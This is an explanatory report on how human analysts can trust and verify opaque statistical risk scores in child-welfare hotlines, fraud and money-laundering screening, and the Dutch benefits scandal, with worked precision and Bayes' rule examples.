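# Trust and verification when analysts work with opaque AI risk scores

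## How risk scores are used in screening work

Some offices have to pick out a few dangerous cases from many ordinary ones. A child-protection hotline chooses which reports of neglect warrant a visit to the family. Banks look for accounts that criminals use to launder money, and online shops try to refuse payments from stolen cards. Many such offices now run a statistical model on every case to produce a risk score, a number that expresses how likely some bad outcome is. A case whose score passes a set threshold becomes a flag, a case marked for human attention. A person then reviews it and decides, or recommends, what to do. This report calls these reviewers "analysts", though their job titles include call screener, fraud investigator and compliance officer. Analysts often cannot find out why a score came out as it did, a problem this report calls "opacity", but they still have to act on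 the score.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is a good case to follow from end to end because the county that runs it has published an unusual amount about it. The Department of Human Services (DHS) in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the tool at its child-protection hotline in August 2016 and still uses it, according to the department's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Before then, hotline staff could search the county's records on a family but had nothing to help them weigh what they found. Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports that during that earlier period staff turned away one in four of the children whom the model would have ranked as highest risk. Of the highest-risk children they did investigate, half entered foster care within two years. Staff also investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases, and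 only 1% of those investigations led to foster care.

Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties have adopted similar tools. More jurisdictions will follow because the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) is paying for pilots. It announced $6 million for them in May (ACF, 2026) and has since awarded the money to ten jurisdictions.

### From a phone call to a score

Suppose a teacher calls the Allegheny County hotline about two brothers who come to school hungry and in dirty clothes. Before any model scores the call, state law determines whether the county must investigate. The county must investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse, whatever the score, but it can choose whether to investigate reports of neglect, like the teacher's, or of a parent's drug use. These discretionary reports made up about 82% of referrals after the county introduced its screening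 tool, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

A call screener takes down the allegation, checks the details against official records and adds anyone else who lives in the household. The screener can also read the family's history in the county's data warehouse, which links records from many public services. The screener then generates a risk score from 1 to 20 with one click. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports an average of 25 to 35 minutes from answering a call to finishing the report. The office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day.

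In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe the second version of the model, which replaced the first in late 2018. The model predicts court-ordered removal from home within two years of a referral. To build it, they started with 45,801 records of children whom the county had investigated after referrals between 2010 and 2014, each with 451 variables drawn from child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation, behavioural-health and birth records. They trained the model on 70% of those records, using a form of regression that discards variables of little predictive use, and it kept 126. They then ranked the predictions and divided the ranking into twenty equal steps, so a child with a score of 20 is in the top 5% of predicted risk.

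A score of 20 is a rank, not a probability. In the test data, about 55% of the referrals that scored 20 ended in a removal. Removal is also not the same as harm, although the county's web page describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm. A judge may leave a mistreated child at home, and some mistreatment is never discovered. Vaithianathan and colleagues concede that such a model might predict how the authorities will respond and miss the underlying danger. To test for this, they compared scores with hospital records and found that the odds of a later hospital visit for injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after others. This association is modest but somewhat reassuring.

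Confusion about what a risk score means is common well beyond Pittsburgh. In *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, Cen, Siderius and colleagues give the example of a 20% chance of rain, which could mean rain for a fifth of the day, on a fifth of such days or over a fifth of the city. They argue that designers of scoring tools are often as unsure as users about which interpretation their scores support.

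### From a score to a decision

When a referral involves two brothers, each gets his own score, but the screener sees a single result based on the higher one. If the younger boy scores 18 and the elder 9, the result is based on the 18. In the workflow described by Allegheny County DHS (2024), a score of 18 or more triggers a high-risk protocol if any child in the household is under 16. The screen then shows the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, so the screener does not learn whether the score was 18, 19 or 20, and the software sets the decision to "screen in", meaning investigate. A low-risk protocol, with a default of no investigation, applies when the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. When neither protocol applies, staff see the number and there is no default.

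The county sets these cut-offs as policy and has changed them. In 2019, the low-risk protocol covered only scores of 10 or less in households where every child was at least twelve. Some referrals get no score because the county has no information about the family beyond facts such as age and address. In April 2017, about one in ten referrals went unscored for this reason.

The screener now writes a recommendation to close the referral, send someone for a preliminary look, or open an investigation. It goes to a supervisor with the case report and the score, and the supervisor decides. A supervisor who finds the report too thin can send it back for more facts. Only a supervisor can override the high-risk protocol's recommendation, and the 2019 rules require a written justification. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed two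 supervisors for a total of an hour and a half, during which they made 14 decisions with the tool, or one every six or seven minutes. The sample is tiny, but it gives an idea of how much checking supervisors can do at this last step.

Supervisors still override the tool routinely. Allegheny County DHS reports that, under the first version of the tool, supervisors investigated only 61% of referrals scoring 18 or more, which the county called "mandatory" screen-ins. They also investigated 31% of referrals in the low band. So the score affects the likelihood of an investigation but doesn't decide whether one happens. If the supervisor sends an investigator to the brothers' home, that investigator never sees the score and so cannot simply repeat it in the findings.

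Work is divided differently in payment fraud screening. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports a study whose main aim was to find out whether explanations of scores improve the decisions of fraud analysts at a large online merchant. The merchant's model scores each transaction from 0 to 1,000. The software approves payments that score below 500 (82.1% of transactions) and declines those above 617 (another 3.2%). Analysts review those in between, plus some transactions that the merchant's own rules pick out. They look at the addresses, goods, device and card history, then approve, reject or escalate to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer.

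An analyst at this merchant mostly sees the cases where the model is least certain and the score is least helpful. A legitimate payment that scores 700 normally gets no human review. At the Allegheny hotline, a person decides every discretionary referral, and the highest scores push that person most strongly towards one answer.

### How often a flag is right

A screening model can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a flag on a case that is not of the kind sought, such as an honest customer or a family that poses no danger to its children. A false negative is a case of the kind sought that the model fails to flag. When a merchant misses a fraud, it loses the goods and pays a surcharge to the card processor, and word of lax checks may attract more fraud. When it blocks an honest customer, it may lose the sale and the customer's later business. At a hotline, a false negative leaves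 a child in danger and a false positive leads to an intrusive inquiry into a family that did not need one, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Lowering the threshold for a flag reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

How many of each an office gets depends on both the model and the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are truly of the kind sought. For example, if criminals use 500 of a bank's 100,000 accounts to launder money, the base rate is 0.5%. The bank in this example has a good model, which flags 80% of the laundering accounts and wrongly flags only 2% of the rest.

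| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundering accounts | 400 | 100 (false negatives) | 500 |
| Honest accounts | 1,990 (false positives) | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,390 | 97,610 | 100,000 |

The bank's analysts receive 2,390 flags, and 400 of them are right. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly of the kind sought, is 400 ÷ 2,390, or about 17%. Five flags in six point at an honest customer. Nothing has gone wrong with the model. Two per cent of a very large group is simply a bigger number than 80% of a very small one. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the model catches and *f* the share of other cases that it wrongly flags, then

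precision = *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If there were ten times as many launderers, the same model's precision would rise to 68%. The bank would have to cut its wrongful flags from 2% of honest accounts to 0.4% to reach even 50% precision at the original base rate.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The model classifies 97.9% of the accounts correctly, whereas a model that flagged nothing would score 99.5%. The flags are still useful, since a flagged account is about 33 times as likely to be a laundering account as one picked at random. But an analyst who dismissed every flag unread would be right five times out of six and would catch no laundering accounts.

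The AFST predicts a much more common outcome than the imaginary bank's model does. In the test data of Vaithianathan and colleagues, its high-risk protocol flagged 23.8% of referrals. Of those flags, 47.6% were right, meaning that a removal followed within two years, and they covered 53.7% of all referrals that ended in a removal. Out of 1,000 referrals, the protocol would flag 238, of which about 113 would end in a removal and 125 would not. Another 98 removals would come from unflagged referrals. These figures imply a base rate of about 21%. The model wrongly flags roughly 16% of referrals that don't end in a removal, eight times the rate of the bank's model, but almost half of its flags are right because the outcome is some forty times as common.

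The test data covered only referrals that the county had investigated, so precision across all calls may differ. A flag that counts as wrong by this measure was not necessarily a waste of time, because the family may have needed help well short of having a child taken away.

An analyst at the bank or the hotline has to tell the correct flags from the false ones. Precision describes the flags only as a group, so knowing that 17% are correct doesn't help the analyst decide whether the account now on the screen is among the 400 correct flags or the 1,990 false ones. The analyst has to verify the particular flag by checking it against evidence that the score did not already use. Opacity makes this difficult because the analyst can't see which evidence the score used. An analyst who discovers that a boy's father has been in jail may take this as confirmation of a high score, when the jail record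 may be part of what made the score high.

Analysts also have to learn. Someone who reviews flags for years should get better at spotting the wrong ones, but only if they find out how the cases turned out and can connect each outcome with whatever in the case produced the score. Finally, analysts must give reasons to other people. A supervisor who overrides the high-risk protocol must give the county a written justification, and parents who find an investigator at the door will want to know why, which a high score alone does little to explain.

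## What makes a score opaque

The same score can be fairly clear to one person and opaque to another. Suppose the hotline's software gives the younger of the two hungry brothers an 18. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) explains that the software keeps a history of every run, including the values of more than 800 variables for each person on the referral. A member of the county's technical staff could open that history and work out what raised the boy's score. The screener who clicked the button sees only the words "high-risk protocol", and the boy's mother sees nothing.

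Philosophers often start from Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts one would cite to explain its output. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out that the relevant parts depend on the person's job. A bank teller who enters loan applications needs to know what belongs in the income and address fields, while an engineer who maintains the model needs to know about its internal variables. By the same reasoning, a hotline screener needs to know which records raised a score and can ignore the hardware.

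Humphreys's definition is too strict because it requires knowing *all* the relevant elements for something to count as transparent, and hardly anyone knows that much about anything, including a colleague's hunch. As Müller (2025) observes in *Deep opacity and AI*, people who ask for transparency usually want a justification good enough for the stakes. The definition is also too loose, because "does not know" covers someone who has not bothered to look. It is more useful to ask whether a person can find out why a score came out as it did, given the time, access and training the job provides.

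### Secrecy, training and complexity

In a 2016 paper on machine-learning algorithms, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where an organisation hides how its system works, perhaps to protect a product or to conceal something embarrassing. The second is lack of technical training, since a person can have the complete formula and not understand it. The third is complexity, which can leave even the people who built the model unable to understand it. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a blog that discussed Burrell's paper, describes this third source as a fundamental mismatch between how humans and algorithms understand the world.

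Burrell separated the three kinds of opacity because they need different remedies, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Publishing a formula ends secrecy but doesn't help a screener who cannot read it. A statistics course might help that screener understand the formula, but not a model that its own builders can't follow. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) adds that secrecy can be hard to remove and is sometimes worth keeping, but software that explains its output could help with the other two problems.

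In 2017, the AFST's builders tried replacing their regression with a more complex model, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of questions about the case. The quarter of children that the random forest scored as riskiest included 77% of those who entered foster care within two years, compared with 58% for the regression. But the builders wrote that they could not clearly explain why the random forest gave one person a higher score than another.

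The builders conceded that the regression was not easy to interpret either, because it had so many overlapping factors. If families with many past referrals also tend to have many past investigations, a regression may put nearly all the weight on one of the two, and that weight reveals little about either. They suggested showing a flag from the random forest alongside the regression score. The county chose another regression for the second version.

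*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that virtually all models trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice, meaning that no human may be able to understand core aspects of how they work. That seems too sweeping for hotline tools. The first AFST gave a non-zero weight to only 112 variables, and anyone with those weights and a family's data could redo the calculation. Explaining why the training data produced those weights is harder, but a screener rarely needs to know that.

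### Opacity, inaccuracy and uncertainty

An opaque score can still predict well. The random forest was harder to explain than the regression but better at finding the children who later entered foster care. Publishing a score's methodology also doesn't guarantee that the score is calculated correctly. Cheng and Chouldechova describe a technical glitch that led the AFST to show screeners miscalculated scores on some referrals.

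Opacity makes errors harder to notice. One Allegheny supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues about rerunning a score and seeing it change from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. The supervisor could not tell whether a software fault had caused the change or someone had updated a linked record in the meantime.

Uncertainty is a separate problem because it remains even when nobody hides anything about the score. In Douglas County, Colorado, a similar tool also scores children from 1 to 20. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that a child with a score of 20 had a 35% chance of being removed from home within two years. An expert who knew every weight in the model would still not know whether a particular child with that score would be removed. Better data might narrow the uncertainty,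 but an explanation of the score would not. The county's software displayed the 35% beside the score, so caseworkers could see how uncertain the prediction was without seeing how the model produced it.

### A simple model that its users could not read

The Douglas County Decision Aide suggests that a score can be opaque even when the model behind it is simple. It uses lasso regression, a simple method by the standards of machine learning. Lasso predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of predictors and caps the total size of the weights, so that the weights on less useful predictors drop to zero.

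Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) describe in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* how they built the tool from 221,519 records, mostly from the Denver area, each covering one child in one referral. They started with 501 predictors and removed 41 that related to race, leaving 460. Of these, 218 concern the family's use of public benefits, 155 its history with child welfare, 51 age and gender, and 10 active cases. The last 26 cover facts about the current referral, such as the number of alleged victims, but not what the caller alleged.

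The builders also tried XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time. It predicted removals better, but they kept the lasso because it was easier to deploy and interpret.

The caseworkers found the score hard to interpret. In three hours of training, they were told that the scores came from child-welfare and public-benefit records. Even so, in meetings that Eiermann and colleagues transcribed, some said they did not know which records the tool used, and others assumed that it counted parents' criminal histories. The model used no parental criminal records, so a caseworker who read of a father's conviction might have set it aside, thinking the score already reflected it.

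The staff's lack of understanding came partly from opacity and partly from not having done the reading, as one of them admitted. They could have looked up which kinds of record the model used, but not why a particular child scored 15, because the software showed none of the predictors behind that child's score. Caseworkers spent about 12 minutes on an average referral, which is far too little time to gather 460 values and do the sum. Zednik notes that Humphreys, too, treated what a person can possibly know as a practical matter that depends on limited time, money and computing power. Interpretability, like opacity, depends on the person, and the lasso was interpretable to its builders but not to the caseworkers.

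### A public model and uninformed screeners

Allegheny County poses the opposite difficulty because it has published so much about the AFST. It listed the variables in the first version and offered the weights on request. The methodology report on the second version, by Vaithianathan and colleagues, has an appendix of weighted variables. Anyone can now learn more about the tool online than many screeners knew.

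For *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed the screeners twice in the tool's first year, receiving 16 and then 18 replies. Most said they understood how the score worked, and all said they were adequately prepared to use it. But when Kawakami and colleagues interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors after about five years of use, they found that most knew very little about how the tool worked or what data it used. Some of the staff had changed by then. The early answers may also have reflected training that dealt largely with policy and procedure, which can teach screeners when to run a score without explaining why it comes out high.

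This ignorance was partly deliberate. According to Kawakami and colleagues, the people who designed and administered the tool gave staff minimal information because they feared that better-informed staff would game it. Written out in full, with a step that usually goes unstated, the argument is:

1. Staff who know how the score works could alter the inputs to get the score they want.
2. Altered inputs spoil the score.
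3. Keeping staff ignorant stops them from altering the inputs.
4. So staff should not know how the score works.

Staff can alter only a few inputs. The software takes most inputs from saved records, and a screener cannot change much without leaving the case file incomplete or inaccurate. The main exceptions are the category of allegation, which the county added to the model in 2018, and the list of people on the referral. One worker said they did not want "to go super crazy on allegations" when that might raise the score unfairly. This is a mild version of what the designers feared. A screener who believes that a family is safe may prefer a lower score to a dispute over the high-risk protocol.

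Changing the inputs can spoil a score or correct it, depending on what the screener changes. The builders fitted the weights to records of real households, so if a screener leaves out an adult to lower the score, the model scores a household that does not exist. But some changes fix mistakes. In one case that staff recalled, a score seemed high mainly because the inputs wrongly included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. A screener who knew how much the father's records counted would know whether the mistake was worth fixing. Screeners who don't know the weights are less likely to manipulate the score, but they are also less likely to correct such mistakes.

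The claim that ignorance prevents tampering is the weakest part of the argument. Screeners and supervisors experimented with the inputs, for instance by running the score with and without a relative. They did this to understand the tool, but the same method would work for someone who wanted a lower score. Secrecy made their understanding less accurate. Many believed, for example, that more people on a report meant a higher score, although the model gives the number of children a negative weight. The weights are also in a public document, where anyone determined to manipulate the score could read them.

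The county's software also keeps a history of every run, so an auditor could look for referrals that someone scored repeatedly with different people on them. Douglas County's tool relies on matching records overnight, so its staff don't see a score until the next day, which rules out quick trial and error.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that organisations' worries about gaming can mask self-serving behaviour. They propose a test, based on the quality of decisions, for when an organisation should have to disclose its methods despite these worries. Allegheny County's long record of publication makes bad faith an unlikely explanation there. Still, managers in any office may find it convenient if staff know too little to dispute a score.

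The case for secrecy is stronger against outsiders. A money launderer who learns that a bank's model reacts to deposits above a certain size can make smaller ones. That is a good reason to hide the model from customers, but not from the bank's own analysts, unless the bank fears they will pass on what they learn. An office could tell its analysts which records the score uses, because a screener who knows that a jail record counts still cannot change that record. It could withhold the exact weights of the few inputs that analysts enter by hand.

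### When a language model writes the reasons

An office could also give the whole case file to a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, and ask for a score from 1 to 20 with a paragraph of reasons. There would be no list of 460 predictors to publish, because any phrase in the caller's account might affect the score. There would also be no weight for a jail record, because none of a language model's billions of weights stands for anything so recognisable. Even if the office published them all, neither an analyst nor the model's developers could tell from them why the boy scored 18.

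Anyone can read a language model's written reasons for a risk score without training in statistics, and an analyst can check the facts they cite. If the reasons mention two earlier referrals, for example, the analyst can look for them in the file. But the reasons are a further output of the model, not a record of the calculation that produced the score. Anyone who has a regression's weighted values can add them up to reproduce its prediction, but nobody can reproduce a language model's score from its written reasons. Analysts need separate evidence to find out whether those reasons reflect how the model produced the score.

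Müller remarks that people who ask "why?" about a decision often want a justification as well as a causal explanation. A language model can give a justification without explaining what caused the score. For example, two boys coming to school hungry is a good reason to visit their home, even if an unrelated phrase in the file produced the score of 18. An analyst could agree with the model's entire justification and still not know what produced the score.

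Updates also make scores harder to understand. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases in which users cannot understand how or why an update changed a model's behaviour. A county that updates a regression can print the old and new weights side by side, but when a developer replaces a language model, the office using it may learn only that the same file now gets a different score.

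If a language model scores the case file, screeners could also manipulate the score through their choice of words, because they write much of the file themselves. A screener could call a kitchen "untidy" instead of "filthy" and run the score again. Staff could alter far more of the input than they can with the AFST, and secrecy would do even less to stop them, because they can try a different word without knowing how the model works.

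## What it takes to verify a flag

An analyst who cannot find out how a score came about may still be able to verify a flag, which means checking it against evidence the score did not use. If the bank's model uses only transfers between accounts, an analyst can look up whether the company that supposedly sent the money exists. The hotline's model uses the category of the teacher's allegation but not what the teacher saw, so a screener can ask how long the two brothers have been coming to school hungry.

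### Checks that only resemble verification

Analysts can do a good deal of checking without adding any evidence, most easily by deciding that the score makes sense. Kawakami and colleagues describe an Allegheny screener who explained a high score for a family with no earlier referrals by pointing to the father's criminal record and the mother's drug use. Those facts may well explain the score, but they don't establish whether the children are in danger. A false positive usually resembles the dangerous cases in the records, so an analyst who looks for reasons behind a wrong flag will tend to find some.

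The screeners also made a game of reading a family's history and betting on the score before running the tool. Someone who wins that bet has learned to predict the tool's score, which is a different skill from predicting harm.

Rereading the data that the model used adds no evidence that a flag is justified, but this is hard to notice because rereading feels like research. Suppose a bank's model flags an account because money leaves it within hours of arriving. The analyst opens the statements, sees the same pattern and concludes that the model was right. But that pattern is why the model flagged the account, and the honest customers it flagged show the pattern too. Going back to the records is useful only for checking whether the model read them correctly. If the transfers belong to another customer with the same name, for example, the flag has no basis.

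A colleague's agreement can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Allegheny's screeners work in an open office and talk over surprising scores, although the protocol assigns each referral to one screener and one supervisor. These conversations can bring in new facts, but they can also just lead a second person to believe the score. If a colleague who has seen the score would have agreed with it whether or not the family was dangerous, the agreement is no evidence about the family. It would be some evidence if the colleague had read the file and formed a view before seeing the score. The county's supervisors receive the score along with the screener's recommendation, so their agreement is not fully independent of the score either.

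### How much a piece of evidence should count

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability, and it is simplest in terms of odds. In the example of the bank with 100,000 accounts, 400 of the 2,390 flags are right and 1,990 are wrong. The odds that a flag is right are therefore about 1 to 5, which is the same as a probability of 17%. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (*p* ÷ *q*),

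where *p* is the share of flagged laundering accounts that show the evidence and *q* is the share of flagged honest accounts that show it. Statisticians call *p* ÷ *q* the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the analysts look up every flagged customer's main supplier in the company register, which the model did not use. The supplier does not exist for half of the launderers and for 5% of the honest customers, who may have misspelled a name or bought from a firm abroad. The likelihood ratio is 50 ÷ 5, or 10, so a missing supplier raises the odds that a flagged customer is a launderer from 1:5 to 2:1. About 200 launderers and 100 honest customers have a missing supplier, so the probability of laundering in that group is about 67%. If the supplier exists, the probability falls to about 10%.

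Now suppose the evidence is that money leaves the account within hours. Across the whole bank, this pattern might also be ten times as common among launderers as among honest customers. But if the model flags accounts because of it, nearly every flagged account shows it, whether the customer is honest or not. Among flagged accounts, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability of laundering stays at 17%. An analyst who multiplies the odds by ten anyway will put that probability at 67%, even though five out of six flagged customers are honest.

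Many cases fall in between because the model used a cruder version of the evidence. For example, it may have used the number of fast transfers but not the fact that they all went to one newly opened account. The table gives the result for several likelihood ratios.

| How common the evidence is among flagged accounts | Odds that the flag is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as common among launderers | 2 to 1 | 67% |
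| Twice as common among launderers | 2 to 5 | 29% |
| Equally common in both groups | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| Ten times as common among honest customers | 1 to 50 | 2% |

An analyst who does not know the model's inputs cannot tell which row applies. The same fact could justify freezing an account or mean nothing, depending on how the model used it, so examining the fact more closely will not settle the question.

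Some staff in Allegheny County were wrong about which factors the score used. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that allegations had no effect on the score, then reran a case with added allegations of drug use and neglect and saw the score rise. Until then, the screener had reason to treat the type of allegation as new evidence, even though the score already reflected some of it. A supervisor believed that a family's use of public assistance raised its score, but the county had dropped welfare records from the model in November 2018. Anyone who discounted a high score for that reason was correcting for a factor the model no longer used.

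Analysts can still do some verification when a model is opaque, because they can be confident that some evidence is new to the model. A model that reads only stored records cannot have used an invoice that the customer sent this morning, or a caller's remark that never went into a database. An analyst who doesn't know the model's inputs is safest relying on evidence of this kind and giving little weight to anything the model might have seen. The drawback is that some of the discounted evidence will have been new after all. This approach is also harder to use if a language model reads the whole file, because the caller's remark becomes an input as soon as the screener types it.

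### What the analyst needs

Verification takes more than a careful reader. The analyst needs:

- Information from outside the score. Someone who sees only the model's own inputs can check the arithmetic at best.
- Knowledge of what the score used. A list of inputs is often enough to prevent double counting, and the analyst can do without the exact weights.
- Time. If each check took half an hour, the bank's 2,390 flags would take one person about 30 weeks.
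- Authority to disagree. A check cannot help anyone if the analyst has to follow the score whatever it turns up.

Analysts can lack the freedom to override a score even where the rules allow it. Allegheny County permits overrides, but some staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they occasionally went along with a high score against their own judgement because managers reviewed how often they departed from the tool.

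### When the tool showed the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County gave researchers a rare chance to see whether working analysts can catch a wrong score. From the AFST's launch in 2016, some database queries returned zeros instead of the real values, so the tool could score a family with several earlier referrals as if it had none. The fault lasted until February 2019, according to Cheng and Chouldechova, and the screeners did not know about it.

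De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with the proper inputs, so they had both the score the screener had seen for each referral and the score the tool should have displayed. They left out referrals the county was legally required to investigate, those that belonged to open investigations and those without a score, which left 11,802. If the screeners had just obeyed the tool, their decisions would have followed the displayed score, and the corrected score would have explained nothing more about those decisions.

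Decisions followed the corrected score more closely than the displayed one. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. They also investigated around 30% of the referrals with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of those whose corrected scores were that low.

The tool should have marked some referrals as "mandatory" investigations, which a supervisor could still override. Staff investigated these referrals at roughly the same rate whatever the screen displayed, even when it showed a score for the risk of removal from home that was more than 12 points too low.

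At the top of the scale, staff investigated 66% of all referrals the screen marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it marked by mistake. Because the 66% includes the mistaken ones, the gap between correctly and mistakenly marked referrals was somewhat wider than nine points.

The corrected score is still only a better-informed prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove the screeners right. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also checked what happened after the investigators' visits. Among investigated referrals with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those that the tool had scored too low and for 15% of the others. Since investigators do not see the score, this is fairly good evidence that the screeners had identified families in real need, although it covers only the referrals they sent for investigation.

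#### Why the screeners could do this

People can catch errors in an opaque score if they have separate information about the case. The screeners were on the phone with the caller and could open the county's databases, which correctly recorded the facts that the software had read as zeros. A screener who looked up a family might find three earlier referrals that the score had missed. The screener could then see that the family was more worrying than its score indicated, without knowing that the software had a fault or how the model weighed earlier referrals.

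Had the system been working, the score would already have counted the three referrals, and the analyst would have learned little new from opening those same databases. Because of the fault, the score left the referrals out, so they were independent evidence. The study is therefore strong evidence that people can compensate for a model that fails to read the records. It is weaker evidence that they can correct a model that reads everything properly and still predicts badly, because the records are then of little help and the analyst needs facts that no database holds.

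Kawakami and colleagues did find screeners using facts of that sort. In one case, the tool gave a low score, but staff investigated because the caller described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the child, a visit the tool had no information about. In other cases, a family had many referrals because separated parents kept reporting each other, and the screener could tell this from the phone call. These are the staff's own accounts of their reasoning, and nobody checked how the cases turned out. Still, they describe verification in the full sense, because the evidence came from outside the score and bore on the particular child.

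#### How much the study can support

The screeners may never have caught any errors. A family that should have scored 19 probably prompted a more alarming call than one that should have scored 13. If screeners ignored the tool and relied on the call, their decisions would still line up with the corrected score.

The screeners took some account of the tool. The county investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after introducing it, but chose different ones. Among referrals whose corrected score put them in the mandatory group, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Cheng and Chouldechova later tested the sceptic's explanation more directly, using 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018. Among referrals with the same displayed score, staff were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate when that score was too low. The gap fell to 12 points after accounting for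 the allegations, the ages and number of people involved, the month and the supervisor. In the same analysis, each extra point on the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by only about 1.1 percentage points, so whatever else the screeners had found out had as much effect as about eleven extra points on the displayed score.

Scores that were too high had a much smaller effect. With the same adjustments, staff were about 4 percentage points less likely to investigate when the displayed score was too high than when it was correct. This figure matters more for verifying flags, because a wrong flag is a score that is too high. The study offers good evidence that analysts catch cases a model has missed, but only slight evidence that they clear people it has wrongly flagged.

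The difference may arise partly because a score that the fault made too low left evidence in the database, such as an earlier referral, while the only sign that a score was too high might be a missing record. Cheng and Chouldechova also suggest that staff may fear leaving a child in danger more than making an unnecessary visit, and that people tend to move towards a machine's advice. Their data cannot separate these explanations. They found no clear evidence that experienced screeners handled the wrong scores better than new ones did.

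The study has other limits because nobody designed the experiment. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, so the screeners rarely saw one that was far off. Some mismatches arose because the facts of a case changed before the researchers recalculated its score, for instance when the county identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator. The county has no reliable record of which children suffered harm, so Cheng and Chouldechova do not claim to measure whether decisions were good.

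De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that many of the screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and that staff who start with a score on the screen may not acquire that habit. They are also unsure what would have happened if the software had displayed its inputs. Screeners might have spotted the false zeros at once, or they might have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the original records, in which case the fault would have done more damage.

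### When reviewers had little to check against

The Dutch benefits office put its reviewers in a much weaker position. From 2013 to 2019, it ran a model each month on new and changed applications for childcare and rent benefits and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for review. For childcare benefit, the model compared each application with past correct and incorrect ones on a few dozen indicators, including the distance between the family's home and the nursery and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

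Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the reviewers received no information about why an application had scored high. The report bases this on an investigation by the Dutch data-protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which quotes the tax authority's written statement that the reviewer does not know why the system picks a case.

Allegheny's screeners did not know why a score was high either, but they had information from a caller and a data warehouse. The Dutch reviewers had little information of their own. The office paid benefits in advance, based on the applicant's own estimate. Blankestijn testified at a hearing of the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of parliament, that the office had no "counter-information" to test that estimate against. Reviewers could telephone applicants, invite them to the counter or write to ask for documents, so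 nearly all the outside evidence they could get had to come from the person under suspicion.

Opacity made it harder to ask for the right evidence. If a reviewer had known that an application was flagged because the nursery was 40 kilometres from the family's home, one telephone call might have established that the mother worked next door to it. A reviewer who did not know the reason for the flag could only ask for proof of everything. According to Amnesty International, parents who tried to find out which information was wrong or missing often got no answer.

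The office then judged the replies so strictly that an honest parent could easily fail. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible, told parliament that until October 2019 a reviewer could treat the whole claim as unjustified because of a missing piece of information or a small unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. The office would then stop the benefit, demand the money back, or both.

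The government later examined what happened to the people the model selected. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports that the model selected almost 93,000 applications and that the office reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them. In a sample of 600 childcare files, reviewers had sent 448 letters asking for documents. In 221 of these cases, the parent replied incompletely or not at all. The office sent a reminder in only 71 of the 221 and reduced or stopped the benefit in the rest without one.

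The share of flags that hold up depends on the check as well as on the model, so a model whose flags hold up 60% to 70% of the time isn't necessarily better than the bank's, at 17%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in six flagged applicants had cheated, that 90% of the cheats failed the check, and that 60% of the honest applicants also failed it because they had missed a letter or a signature. Then 65% of the reviews would end in a cut, which is within the Dutch range, but only 23% of the families who lost money would have cheated. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, so failing the check would hardly change the odds that an applicant had cheated.

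The real share of honest families is unknown. The model was meant to find incorrect applications, which need not be fraudulent, and some of the reductions will have been right. The 2024 study did not assess whether the model selected the right people or whether reviewers decided individual cases correctly.

The citizenship indicator also created a risk of double counting. The regulator found that reviewers could see an applicant's nationality, because entitlement to benefits partly depends on it. A reviewer who treated foreign nationality as a further reason for suspicion would have counted it twice, with no way of knowing that the score already included it. It is uncertain whether reviewers did this, and the sampled files did not mention nationality.

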